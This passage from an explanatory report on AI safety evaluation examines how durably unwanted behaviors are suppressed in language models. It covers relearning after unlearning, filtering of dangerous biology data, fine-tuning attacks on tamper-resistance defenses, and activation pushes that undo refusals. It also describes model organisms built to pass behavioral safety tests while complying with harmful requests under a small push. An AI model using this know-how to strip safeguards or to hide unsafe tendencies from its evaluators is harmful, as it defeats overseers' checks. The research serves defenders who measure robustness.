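Unrelated training did not bring this behavior back. After training on the 6,000 reasoning examples, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 3.6% to 0.9% in the model where supervised fine-tuning had suppressed the behavior, and barely changed in the others. The same data had doubled the rate of cheating in the other model organism, so one behavior's resistance to unrelated training is weak evidence that another behavior will resist it.

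### Longer suppression takes longer to undo

Those experiments used a fixed length of suppressing training. Luo and colleagues varied it to see how it affects relearning. They used the artificial grammar mentioned earlier, in which a single symbol grows into a sequence of 16 tokens through four levels of rules. Each symbol has six possible expansions. They pretrained a small network on the full grammar and then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six. When fine-tuning began, the network used one of the deleted rules half the time. It soon stopped using them almost entirely, but they continued fine-tuning it long after that.

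They saved the network at many points along the way and retrained each saved version on the full grammar. The relearning time was the number of steps until the network again used deleted rules 45% of the time, close to the original 50%. For comparison, they trained the same network on the full grammar from random weights.

The longer the suppressing training had lasted, the longer the network took to relearn the rules at every level of the grammar. When retraining began soon after the rules had disappeared from the output, the network relearned the upper three levels faster than a random network learned them, with the largest advantage at the top. By the latest checkpoint, it relearned only the top level faster than a random network did, and it relearned the lower three levels more slowly.

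At the lowest level, by contrast, a random network learned the rules within very few steps, and the suppressed network always needed more because it first had to undo the suppression. So if a suppressed model relearns an easy behavior no faster than a model trained from random weights, the behavior may still be partly there. These relearning times come from a single run, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

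Relearning had begun to slow down while the network's internal representation of the deleted rules was still intact, so lost knowledge cannot be the only cause. Luo and colleagues explain that continued fine-tuning keeps making the deleted rules less probable, even after they have practically vanished from the output. Suppose, for example, that a model gives an unwanted word a probability of one in a thousand, and after more training one in a million. A test with 100 prompts would usually not find the word in either case. But training acts on the scores from which the model computes its probabilities, so the difference is better measured in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are about −6.9 in the first case and −13.8 in the second. During relearning, the loss pushes the word's score up in proportion to 1 − p, which is almost exactly 1 in both cases. If nothing else differs, the model therefore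 needs about twice as many steps to reach even odds from one in a million as from one in a thousand.

The number of fine-tuning steps needed to bring a behavior back depends on both how far training has lowered the behavior's probability and how much of the mechanism that produces it remains. Relearning can take a long time even if the model's representation of the behavior is fully intact, because the behavior is strongly suppressed. To tell which factor is responsible, an evaluator also has to look at the activations.

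Prompting alone did not reveal the deleted rules. The researchers gave the suppressed network the first half of a sequence, often written with deleted rules, and let it write the second half. It continued the sequence correctly but almost always used the permitted rules. Much later in the suppression training, it could no longer correctly continue a first half that contained deleted rules. Between those two stages, a test of outputs would have found almost no sign of the deleted rules, although brief retraining restored most of them.

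The experiment with English and French described earlier shows how much the choice of control matters. Once the bilingual model had trained on English alone for 1,000 steps or more, it took nearly as long to relearn French as a model that had only ever read English took to learn it. Both models learned French faster than a network with random weights, because knowing English helps with French. Comparing the bilingual model only with the random network would have suggested that much of its French survived, when most of its advantage came from English.

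### A secret that returned in one step

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) gives an example of shallow suppression. Rupa and Andy trained a four-layer model with about 810,000 parameters to recite a secret sentence. They then edited different parts of the model so that it stopped reciting the sentence, and tested how quickly the sentence came back. They counted it as recovered once the model gave it a probability above 0.90.

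When they trained directly on the secret, it returned after one step if they had edited the value matrix (the part of the attention layers that carries content from one position to another), and after two or three steps with the other edits. They conclude that none of the edits made the secret harder to restore. When they trained instead on background text that never mentioned the secret, its probability in the edited model stayed below 0.0026 over 50 steps. The measured depth of the same suppression therefore depended on the training data. It was one step with the secret itself, but censored at 50 steps with background text because the secret had not returned by then.

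The counts of one to three steps are too small to rank the edits. The unedited model, which still knew the secret, took two steps on the same test, so a one-step difference means little. The direct test also lacked a control model that had never seen the secret, so the secret's fast return may only show that a short string is easy to memorize.

Rupa and Andy have other evidence that the memory was still there. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell the secret from a similar harmless text. The probe still did this perfectly after they edited the value matrix. But each model held only one secret, so the probe could have succeeded by recognizing that one text, as they acknowledge. The only intervention they found that reduced the probe's accuracy to chance was zeroing the embeddings of the secret's characters (the numbers through which the characters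 enter the model). In the relearning test, it took only two training steps to reverse the edit to the embeddings. If that edit was the same intervention, the secret can return quickly even when the probe can't detect it, and the speed probably reflects how easy the string is to learn.

### When the model never learned it

O'Brien and colleagues tried to fine-tune dangerous biology knowledge into models that had learned little of it in pretraining. They had filtered the pretraining data by dropping every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, which removed roughly 8% of the documents. They then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 biology documents, using each document twice, in batches of 16 text segments. This is the run of up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens mentioned earlier. Of the four runs on each model, two changed all the weights and two trained only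 a small set of added weights.

The filtered models resisted this better than models with circuit breaking, the strongest safeguard added after pretraining that the researchers tested. The researchers estimate that filtering improved on such safeguards more than tenfold. As described earlier, fine-tuning undid some of these safeguards within 16 steps.

The size of the effect depends on the test. For the multiple-choice test, the researchers first removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model got 43.2% right and the filtered ones about 34%, where guessing would give 25%. The filtered models were only about nine percentage points below the unfiltered one, so a small gain from fine-tuning closes much of the gap. In a harder version, the model does not see the options, and the researchers check which answer it assigns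 the highest probability. The filtered models started at chance on this version, and the contrast was clearer.

Ten thousand steps is a large number next to other results, but the 305 million tokens involved are only about 0.06% of the 550 billion used to pretrain each model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) puts the price of one of their full fine-tuning runs at about $50. Obtaining the data may be the bigger obstacle, and the number of steps doesn't measure that effort. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the documents and test questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

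Fine-tuning a model and then giving it a prompt with a passage that contained the answer was more effective than either attack alone. Unlike filtering, circuit breaking stopped a model from using the passage. But no model withstood the combined attack, even with both safeguards in place.

Later studies have tested filtering in other kinds of model, with mixed results. The protein study removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 35 million and 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the models' performance almost entirely, although larger models needed more computation. Unlike the language models in the biology test, these models could reach the restoration threshold, so the experiment gives an actual depth instead of only a lower bound.

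*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo2-7B, a model of DNA sequences whose developers had also filtered its training data. The model became much better at predicting viral sequences within 100 steps of fine-tuning on them. Fine-tuning barely improved its ability to help predict how virulent a virus is, because much of that ability was already there. A simple classifier trained on 37 examples could extract useful information about virulence from the model's activations before fine-tuning. The model seems to have learned this from related data that the filter let through, so filtering does not guarantee that a model lacks the ability it was meant to prevent.

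Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, which were pretrained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behavior than unfiltered ones. They suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove, while a tendency such as rudeness or compliance doesn't require any particular knowledge. The cheating experiment fits this explanation, since GPT-OSS-20B followed planted hints about a quarter of the time before anyone had trained it to.

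A suppressed model can need more fine-tuning to show a behavior than a model that never learned it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models on filtered text, repeatedly pausing to train them to do worse on medical text. They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At one billion parameters, this took more than 20 times as many tokens as it did after filtering alone. Training the models away from knowledge they never fully had made that knowledge harder to acquire. Similarly, after very long suppression, a random network learned the lower levels of the artificial grammar faster than the suppressed model relearned them.

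## How much does the count depend on how the fine-tuning is done?

In the same model, an unwanted behavior can stay suppressed through thousands of fine-tuning steps at one learning rate and return within fifty at another. How much each step changes the model depends on the learning rate, the batch size, the optimizer, the training data and the share of the weights being trained. Someone trying to restore the behavior can choose all of these, so a step count from one arbitrary setup can greatly overstate how deeply the behavior is suppressed.

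### What goes into a step

Each step in O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiments covered up to about 33,000 tokens of scientific text. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a different study from the one on rescaled weights described earlier, used six multiple-choice questions per step. A hundred steps therefore means up to about 3.3 million tokens in the first study and 600 questions in the second.

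The count can depend on the optimizer, the rule that turns the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight) into a change in the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight by the learning rate times its gradient. AdamW, a common choice for language models, also divides this change by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate however small its gradient is. With a gradient of 0.001 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, SGD moves a weight by 10⁻⁷ and AdamW moves it about a thousand times as far. When Rosati and colleagues retrained one unlearned model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, it relearned the material in an average of 26 steps with AdamW and 60 with an optimizer called Sophia. With a third optimizer, Muon, it had not relearned the material after 765 steps.

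Many people fine-tune with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and usually needs higher learning rates. When Rosati and colleagues added weights to three layers of GPT-OSS-20B, they needed between 193 and 580 steps, depending on the learning rate, to make most answers harmful. They also report undoing the model's safeguards in as few as 70 steps with added weights in a single layer, so training a smaller share of the weights does not always take longer.

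### The learning rate in the simplest case

Close to a minimum, a smooth loss looks roughly like a parabola. For a single weight w with best value w*, the loss is ½c(w − w*)², where c is the curvature, and its slope is c(w − w*). Gradient descent subtracts the learning rate η times the slope, so the error e = w − w* becomes

e − ηce = (1 − ηc)e.

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηc, so t steps multiply it by (1 − ηc)^t. When ηc is small, shrinking the error to a fraction f of its starting size takes about ln(1/f) / (ηc) steps, so doubling the learning rate halves the number of steps. The table shows how many steps it takes to remove 90% of the error when c is 10.

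| Learning rate | Error multiplied each step by | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.999 | 2,302 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 230 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | 22 |
| 0.2 | −1 | never |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | never, and the error grows |

At learning rates above 1/c, each step overshoots the minimum, and at 2/c or higher, training doesn't converge. An evaluator who chose the lowest rate and stopped at 500 steps would know only that the count is above 500, because 61% of the error would remain. At the best rate, one step is enough.

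A real model has many directions with different curvatures, and they all share one learning rate. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 and another a curvature of 1. The learning rate has to stay below 2/100 or the steep direction becomes unstable. At 0.01, the steep direction reaches its minimum in one step, while the gentle one needs 230 steps to lose 90% of its error. The gentler directions therefore determine how long training takes, because the steepest one limits the learning rate.

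*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* derives a similar rule for a model's internal representations. In a linear approximation, T steps of relearning reverse about 1 − exp(−kσ²T) of the change made by unlearning along a given direction, where σ² is the variance of the representations along that direction and k is a constant. By the time one direction has recovered 90%, another with a hundredth of the variance has recovered only about 2%. How soon a behavior returns therefore depends on which directions it relies on.

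AdamW doesn't follow the parabola formula exactly, because it rescales the gradients. But when the gradients consistently point in the same direction, the number of steps is still roughly proportional to 1/η, as it was for suppression in the artificial grammar.

### Defenses that held only at low learning rates

Rosati and colleagues tested ten earlier defenses at several learning rates. To test the unlearning defenses, they took models released by other researchers and fine-tuned them on 1,020 questions from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to weapons. They stopped once a model answered more than 60% of 255 other questions correctly, or after 510 steps. The learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. No run reached the target at lower rates, and training at higher rates damaged the models.

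At the lowest learning rate, most of the unlearned models never reached 60%. These included one made with RMU, which pushes activations toward a random direction, and one made with TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. At the highest learning rate, the RMU model reached 60% after 23 steps on average and the TAR model after 66. The researchers conclude that some methods slowed relearning, but only at smaller learning rates.

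They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models on harmful answers until a classifier judged more than 60% of the models' responses harmful. The table compares an undefended Llama model with models protected by TAR and by RepNoise, which pushes the activations that harmful text produces toward noise.

| Learning rate | No added defense | TAR | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 293 steps | not within 2,597 | not within 2,597 |
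| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 96 | 103 | 216 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 76 | 76 | 143 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 63 | 76 | 130 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 46 | 63 |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR seems to multiply the number of steps an attacker needs by almost nine or more. At the other rates it adds at most 13 steps, a difference too small to mean much because the models may not all share the same base. RepNoise is more consistent, roughly doubling the count at most rates. The ratio between a model's count and a control's therefore also changes with the learning rate, so comparing the two does not correct for a badly chosen rate.

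The result at the lowest rate also depends heavily on the restoration threshold. After 2,597 steps, the TAR model gave harmful responses 58.1% of the time, just under the threshold, while the RepNoise model did so 9.8% of the time. Both readings are censored, but with a threshold of 55%, only the RepNoise reading would be.

As the learning rate rose, step counts in these experiments fell more slowly than the inverse rule predicts. A model unlearned with the ELM method took 120 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 33 at 5 × 10⁻⁶, 23 at 10⁻⁵ and 20 at 3 × 10⁻⁵. Given the 120 steps at the lowest rate, the rule predicts 24, 12 and 4 at the others. One likely reason for the gap is the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs from zero. Here it lasted a tenth of the planned run, or about 51 steps. If progress depends on the sum of the learning rates over all steps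 so far, the predictions become about 42, 30 and 17, which are closer overall to the measured counts.

The fastest runs therefore finished before the learning rate reached its stated value. On the same assumption, planning a run ten times as long would lengthen the warm-up and roughly triple the number of steps a fast run needs to succeed, even with the same model, data and stated learning rate.

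### Slowing training on purpose

If curvature limits the learning rate, a developer could try to protect a model by raising its curvature before release. Rosati and colleagues call this convergence-rate control. They start from standard results on how many training steps guarantee getting close to a solution. In these results, L is an upper limit on the curvature in any direction, and d is the distance from the starting weights to the solution. Ordinary gradient descent needs at most about (Ld)²/ε² steps to bring the slope below ε. For a bowl-shaped loss, the best possible method that uses only slopes needs about √(2Ld²/ε) steps to bring the loss within ε of its minimum.

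Both numbers grow with L and d. Increasing d is difficult because a pretrained model's weights are already close to good solutions for many tasks. A developer could also try to trap training in a bad local minimum, but such traps are rare, hard to find and possible to escape, so the remaining option is to change the curvature.

Some changes to a model's weights raise the curvature of the loss without changing the outputs. Suppose part of a network multiplies its input by u and then by v, both equal to 1. Making u a thousand times larger and v a thousand times smaller leaves the output the same. But with an input of 1 and a squared-error loss, ½(vu − y)², the curvature along v is u², which rises from 1 to a million. Gradient descent then needs a learning rate below about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to stay stable. At that rate, a weight elsewhere in the network with a curvature of 1 would need more than a million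 steps to lose 90% of its error.

The researchers' defense, SpecDef, does this to a few of a model's weight matrices by enlarging the directions each matrix stretches most, then adds a layer that cancels the effect. Treating ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B took under 15 seconds, and scores on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed. On an unlearned Llama model with a multiplier of 10,000, every fine-tuning run at all five learning rates broke down, usually by the first test at step 10. The model's accuracy on the biology questions was then about 20%.

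Rosati and colleagues treat such a breakdown as a successful defense, because an attacker wants a model that works. They stop a run when perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, has doubled. They report the breakdown as a count of 10 steps, which is fewer than most undefended models need to relearn the material. A reader who didn't know the model had broken down would mistake the best-protected model for the weakest.

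Smaller multipliers could weaken a model's resistance to fine-tuning. The RepNoise model that had resisted for 2,597 steps at the lowest learning rate resisted for only 40 with a multiplier of 1,000, and it kept its general language ability. The researchers suggest that RepNoise had worked by lowering the curvature. The model learned nothing from the rescaling, so its earlier resistance must have come largely from how little effect each step had at that rate.

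The paper also proves that an attacker who knows about this kind of defense can restore fast training by making the model larger, and that the extra size needed grows only with the logarithm of the defender's multiplier. In a test on a model with 360 million parameters, undoing multipliers of 100,000, one million and ten million took about 4, 6 and 10 times as many parameters. With the largest multiplier, the average step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, a slowdown that a step count would not show. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accordingly treats the computation per step and the number of steps as separate variables.

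Rosati and colleagues conclude that convergence-rate control cannot guarantee security against a determined attacker. They still see a use for it where nobody is attacking, such as stopping a company from removing safeguards by accident, but even there SpecDef also prevents harmless fine-tuning. The proof applies to defenses that slow training down and does not show that an attacker can easily teach a model something it never learned.

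### When other settings change the verdict

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) mainly propose a way to predict relearning from the weights, but they also varied the attack. They used a one-billion-parameter model that had learned facts about invented authors and then unlearned a tenth of them. They measured recovery by extraction strength, which is one minus the share of a passage the model must be given before it can complete the rest word for word. If it needs the first 60%, the extraction strength is 0.4.

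The table covers three unlearning methods. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the model to treat the forgotten text as a bad answer. FRP, the researchers' own method, zeroes the weights that matter more for the forgotten text than for the rest. The control never trained on the forgotten text. Every run used both forgotten and retained text, for one epoch (one pass through the data) unless the table gives another number.

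| Fine-tuning | Control | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| AdamW, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| AdamW, 10⁻⁵ | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| AdamW, 10⁻⁴ | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |
| SGD, 10⁻⁴ | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
| Adagrad, 10⁻⁴ | 0.083 | 0.597 | 0.208 | 0.137 |
| AdamW, 10⁻⁵, 10 epochs | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

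With AdamW at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, RMU looks like the most durable of the three methods. Doubling the learning rate makes it the least durable by far. At 10⁻⁴ the three are nearly equal, but only because training has damaged all the models. The RMU model's general ability score, for example, drops from 0.581 to 0.445.

SGD recovered practically nothing from any model, with or without momentum, a common addition that carries part of each step over into the next. A fifth optimizer, Adafactor, damaged the models so much that its results are weak evidence about durability. Chen and colleagues ran every optimizer at 10⁻⁴, a rate that was too high for AdamW and probably far too low for SGD, so their comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that the optimizer matters more than the learning rate. A fair comparison would tune the learning rate for each optimizer separately.

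The training data also made a large difference. With AdamW at 10⁻⁵, the RMU model's extraction strength was 0.039 after training on retained text alone, 0.038 after forgotten text alone, and 0.461 after both. The researchers attribute the combined attack's strength to its access to the forgotten examples. But an epoch over both sets takes about ten times as many steps as one over the forgotten text, so the extra training may account for part of the gap. A different RMU model in the same paper reached 0.420 after training on the forgotten text alone, so results from one checkpoint may not hold for others made with the same method.

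Longer training narrowed the differences between methods. After ten epochs all three models had recovered most of the text, although the control had also learned some of it by then. The RMU model reached a threshold of 0.2 by the first epoch, the NPO model by the second and the FRP model by the third. These results still favor FRP, although it reduced general ability somewhat. The FRP model's general ability score was 0.405 before the attack, compared with 0.581 for the RMU model.

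Chen and colleagues discard any setting in which no model recovered much, because a weak attack cannot reveal differences in durability. This is sensible here because other attacks had shown that the models could recover. But if every model in a test were durable, discarding those settings would remove the evidence of it. An evaluator can avoid this problem by including a model known to relearn easily and checking that the attack works on it.

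### How reported resistance shrank

In August 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and called it the first method to remain robust under their own red-teaming. Four months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues used case studies in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* to argue against relying too heavily on current versions of such defenses.

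The order of the training data is easy to overlook. If every repeated run uses the same order, the results cannot show how much they depend on it. Rosati and colleagues credit Qi and colleagues with improvements to their own tests, such as shuffling the data differently in each run.

Later test results, including the 16-step one from Che and colleagues, supported the warning. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison, partly because it had resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged unrelated abilities in earlier tests.

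The filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues then resisted up to 10,000 steps, far more than in earlier results. When Rosati and colleagues tested one of these models, it failed to reach 60% within 510 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, but reached it in about 126 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵. O'Brien and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁵ throughout, so the learning rate alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two sets of results.

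The data probably matter more. The 10,000-step run trained on scientific papers, while the 126-step run trained on about 750 questions from the same benchmark as the test. Training on such questions can teach a model test-taking tricks as well as biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the full benchmark right, and the filtered model started at 41%. That trick alone cannot explain a score above 60%, but it could explain part of the rise. Because the two counts measure different tasks, the 126-step result does not refute the longer one, but it shows that 10,000 steps is not a general lower bound for the filtered model.

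### Reporting the cheapest success

Because suppression depth is a minimum, an evaluator has to search over fine-tuning settings and report the lowest count that succeeds. For AdamW, a reasonable search runs from learning rates too low to teach the model anything to rates high enough to damage it. Other optimizers need their own ranges. The evaluator should also report which settings the search covered and whether the model still worked afterward. TamperBench, a benchmark discussed later, automates such a search.

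Counts vary between runs, so the lowest count from several settings is likely to be partly luck. In the relearning tests by Rosati and colleagues, a model unlearned with gradient ascent took an average of 223 steps at one learning rate, with a standard deviation of 248 across three runs. An evaluator should therefore repeat the setting that gave the lowest count with new random seeds and report the average of the new runs.

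For the model unlearned with TAR, the fastest setting took about 66 steps, but trying all five learning rates once took about 844, including 510 at a rate that never succeeded. An attacker who has to find the best setting therefore needs closer to 844 steps, while one who already knows it, for instance because someone has published it, needs about 66.

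## How large a push on the model's internal activations is needed?

An evaluator can also try to bring a behavior back without any training, by changing the activations while the model processes a request. In three small models built for the purpose, a push about 6% as large as the activations made them comply with most of the harmful requests they had refused. Four released models with safety training reacted much less to pushes of that size.

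With fine-tuning, the model may learn the behavior from the training examples. A push on the activations avoids that problem, but a large enough push can make a model produce almost anything.

### How the measurement works

At each layer, the activations for one token form a list of numbers, 2,304 of them in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The evaluator picks a layer, adds a vector δ (the push) to its list h, and runs the later layers on h + δ. The evaluator tries larger and larger pushes, and the depth is the smallest size that reaches the restoration threshold. If a model complies with 5% of requests under a push of size 3 and 60% under one of size 6, its depth at a 50% threshold is between 3 and 6.

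Small pushes often have almost no effect. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, describe activations as lying in basins, regions where later layers tend to cancel small disturbances. In Llama 3 8B Instruct they found one basin for refusing and another for complying. Pushing the activations at the first token of a reply into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless question. If suppression works this way, the rate of the unwanted behavior stays flat until the push crosses the edge of the basin, then rises quickly. Testing only widely spaced push sizes therefore gives a rough estimate of how deeply the behavior is suppressed.

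The distance to the edge also varies from one text to another. Finlayson and colleagues pushed Llama 3.1 8B from English toward Chinese, using a single push size tuned on English Wikipedia. On other web text, the model's next token was still in a language other than Chinese 8.2% of the time, not counting punctuation and other tokens that fit any language. This fell to 6.6% when they chose the size separately for each token, aiming for the middle of the neighboring basin. The improvement fits their hypothesis that a push can fail by overshooting a basin as well as by falling short of it.

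### Measuring the size of a push

The size of a push (the perturbation norm) can be measured by the vector's length (the ℓ2 norm), the square root of the sum of its squared entries, or by its largest single change (the ℓ∞ norm). Changing all 2,304 numbers by 0.01 gives a largest change of 0.01 and a length of 0.01 × √2304 = 0.48. Changing one number by 0.48 gives the same length, but the largest change is 48 times as big. A limit on the largest change forces the push to spread over many numbers, while a limit on length also allows a concentrated push.

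The size of a push means little until the evaluator compares it with the length of the activations. Activations usually grow longer from layer to layer, so a push of length 5 might be 10% of the activation's length at an early layer and 1% at a late one. Researchers often divide the length of the push by the layer's typical activation length, or norm. A push of 6% of the activation's length, at right angles to it, turns the activation by about 3.4 degrees.

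In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotate an activation while keeping its length constant, and measure the smallest angle at which the activations near the end of the model change by more than a set amount. Any change that large counts, whether or not a particular behavior returns. They first tried one threshold for all directions, but by one measure some directions had about 70 times as much effect as others. Some never reached the threshold, and others crossed it almost at once. They then set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, so angles from different pairs are not directly comparable. Similarly, an evaluator who adjusted the restoration threshold to each model could not directly compare the results across models.

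The total size of the push also depends on how many tokens receive it. If each of 25 tokens gets a push of length 1, the combined length is √25 = 5, and with 100 tokens it is 10. Researchers should therefore specify whether a reported length is per token or total.

### Fixed, optimized and random pushes

A fixed push, called steering, adds the same vector for every prompt. Researchers usually find its direction by averaging the activations for two kinds of text, such as refused and answered requests, and subtracting one average from the other. For an optimized push, a program searches for the most effective vector within a size limit, usually for each prompt separately. Depth is the smallest push that works, so an optimized push usually gives a tighter upper bound, but a fixed one shows that a single change works across many prompts.

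A random push of equal size serves as a control to measure how often refusals break down simply because something has disturbed the model. When the activations consist of 2,304 numbers, a random direction typically overlaps any given direction by only about 1/√2304, or 2%. A random push of 6% of the activations' length therefore moves them only about 0.1% of that length in the direction that matters.

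Purely random directions are a weak control because they don't resemble the differences between real texts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built a stricter control by averaging the differences between the activations for randomly paired texts. These directions have the same statistical structure as a steering direction but no shared meaning. They then compared pushes along a single direction with pushes along an equal mixture of two. If the model is equally sensitive to both directions, the sine of the angle needed for the mixture is larger in their formula by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p), and they fitted p to the data. For directions with a meaning, such as gender or wealth, p was about 2.3, so the mixture needs a push about 5% larger. For random directions p was about 2, so the mixture needs the same size of push as a single direction. Models thus seem to be more sensitive to meaningful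 directions, although the effect is small by this test.

Pushing along a meaningful direction that is unrelated to refusal can also weaken refusals. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), a push toward "self-awareness" raised the attack success rate on Qwen 14B from 4% to 42%. The effect correlated with a direction's overlap with the model's refusal direction, and it shrank when the researchers removed that overlap. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) found almost no such overlap in the harmful directions it examined, so overlap may explain only some cases. An evaluator who claims that a particular direction controls a behavior should compare it with unrelated meaningful directions as well as random ones.

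### Models built to give way

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built model organisms that pass ordinary safety tests but comply with harmful requests after a small push to their activations. They started from the safety-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They then trained each model to behave like the original in normal use, but to comply with harmful requests when a fixed vector, with a length 6% of the typical activation norm, was added at one middle layer. They call the results dissociated models because their outward behavior doesn't reflect their internal state.

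The ordinary tests did not consistently reveal the change. On 60 plain harmful requests, the dissociated models complied no more often than the originals, and they answered harmless questions about as often. On 15 requests with simple jailbreak wording, the Llama version did worse than its original and the Gemma version did better. A probe trained to tell refusals from harmful answers by the activations during the response gave almost identical scores on the original and dissociated models.

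The models did respond differently to the pushes. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model complied with, and the number of fine-tuning steps on harmful examples before compliance reached 80%. "Safe" is the original model and "Diss." is the dissociated one.

| Test | Gemma: safe | Gemma: diss. | Llama: safe | Llama: diss. | Qwen: safe | Qwen: diss. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
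| No push | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 13% | 5% |
| Optimized push | 3% | 54% | 9% | 86% | 48% | 82% |
| Random push of equal length | 1% | 0% | 5% | 1% | 12% | 7% |
| Fixed push | 0% | 96% | 8% | 83% | 17% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning onset | 10 steps | 5 | 16.7 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Fine-tuning onset, other data | 20 steps | 13.3 | 11.7 | 5 | 18.3 | 5 |

All three kinds of push had the same length, 6% of the activation norm, and were applied at the layer where training had planted the weakness. The fixed push follows the direction used in training, so its success mainly confirms that training planted the weakness as intended. The optimized push is stronger evidence because a search found its direction, in 16 steps per request, without using the one from training. The search was still easier because the right layer and a sufficient size were already known.

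The results for Qwen are the weakest. The optimized push made the safe Qwen model comply with 48% of requests and the dissociated model with 82%, so the safe model's own susceptibility to the push explains much of the dissociated model's compliance.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the size of the fixed push from 3% to 24% of the activation norm, on 24 requests. The dissociated Llama model already complied with 75% of the requests at 3%, so with a threshold of 50%, its suppression depth in this direction is at most 3%. The safe Llama model never complied with more than 8% of the requests at any layer or size, so its depth is only known to be more than 24%. The two depths differ at least eightfold in this direction, although another direction might work better on the safe model.

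Random pushes were no longer harmless at the largest size, 24%. The dissociated Gemma and Llama models still refused everything, but the Qwen model complied with 92% of requests at its most sensitive layer. A claim that only one direction is dangerous can therefore be true at one push size but false at another. This sweep used only one random direction per layer, so the average effect of a random push could be quite different.

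The fine-tuning results agree with the results from the pushes but are less precise. The researchers tested each model every 5 steps, so a recorded onset of 5 could be anywhere from step 1 to step 5. The first onset row used data from the same source as the data for constructing the models. With unrelated harmful data, the dissociated models still reached the threshold sooner, but on Gemma the averages were only 13.3 and 20 steps, over three runs that varied by several steps.

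Measurements of the activations suggest how the models can refuse and still be so close to complying. The researchers drew a line from the safe model's average activation, at 0, to an openly harmful model's, at 1. At the end of a harmful request, the dissociated models were at 0.98 or 0.99 in the middle layer. By the last layer they had moved back to 0.10 on Gemma, 0.41 on Llama and 0.14 on Qwen, and they refused. The fixed push largely prevented this move back, leaving the last layer at 0.52 on Gemma, 0.92 on Llama and 0.90 on Qwen.

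In another test, the researchers copied the dissociated models' middle-layer activations into the safe models, which then complied with 17% (Gemma), 55% (Llama) and 43% (Qwen) of requests. Copying in the safe models' own activations led to compliance rates of 0%, 2% and 13%. The dissociated models' activations therefore contain much of what produces the harmful answer, even when those models refuse.

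The same measurements weaken the claim that nobody could detect these models without a push. The probe read the activations during the response, when the models were refusing. Reading them at the end of the request would have shown a large difference, but the researchers needed an openly harmful version of each model to know which direction to check.

### A score for damage per unit of push

To summarize such tests, Jiang and colleagues define the Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS). Let S(y) be a harmlessness score for the model's normal answer and S(y′) the score for its answer under a push δ. For one prompt,

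LVS = max(0, S(y) − S(y′)) / (ln(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the push. If harmlessness drops by 1.2 under a push of length 5, the score is 1.2 / ln 6, or about 0.67. The small constant prevents division by zero. The score for a model is the median over all prompts.

A high LVS means shallow suppression. LVS measures the damage caused by a push of limited size, whereas depth is the size of the smallest push that causes a fixed amount of damage.

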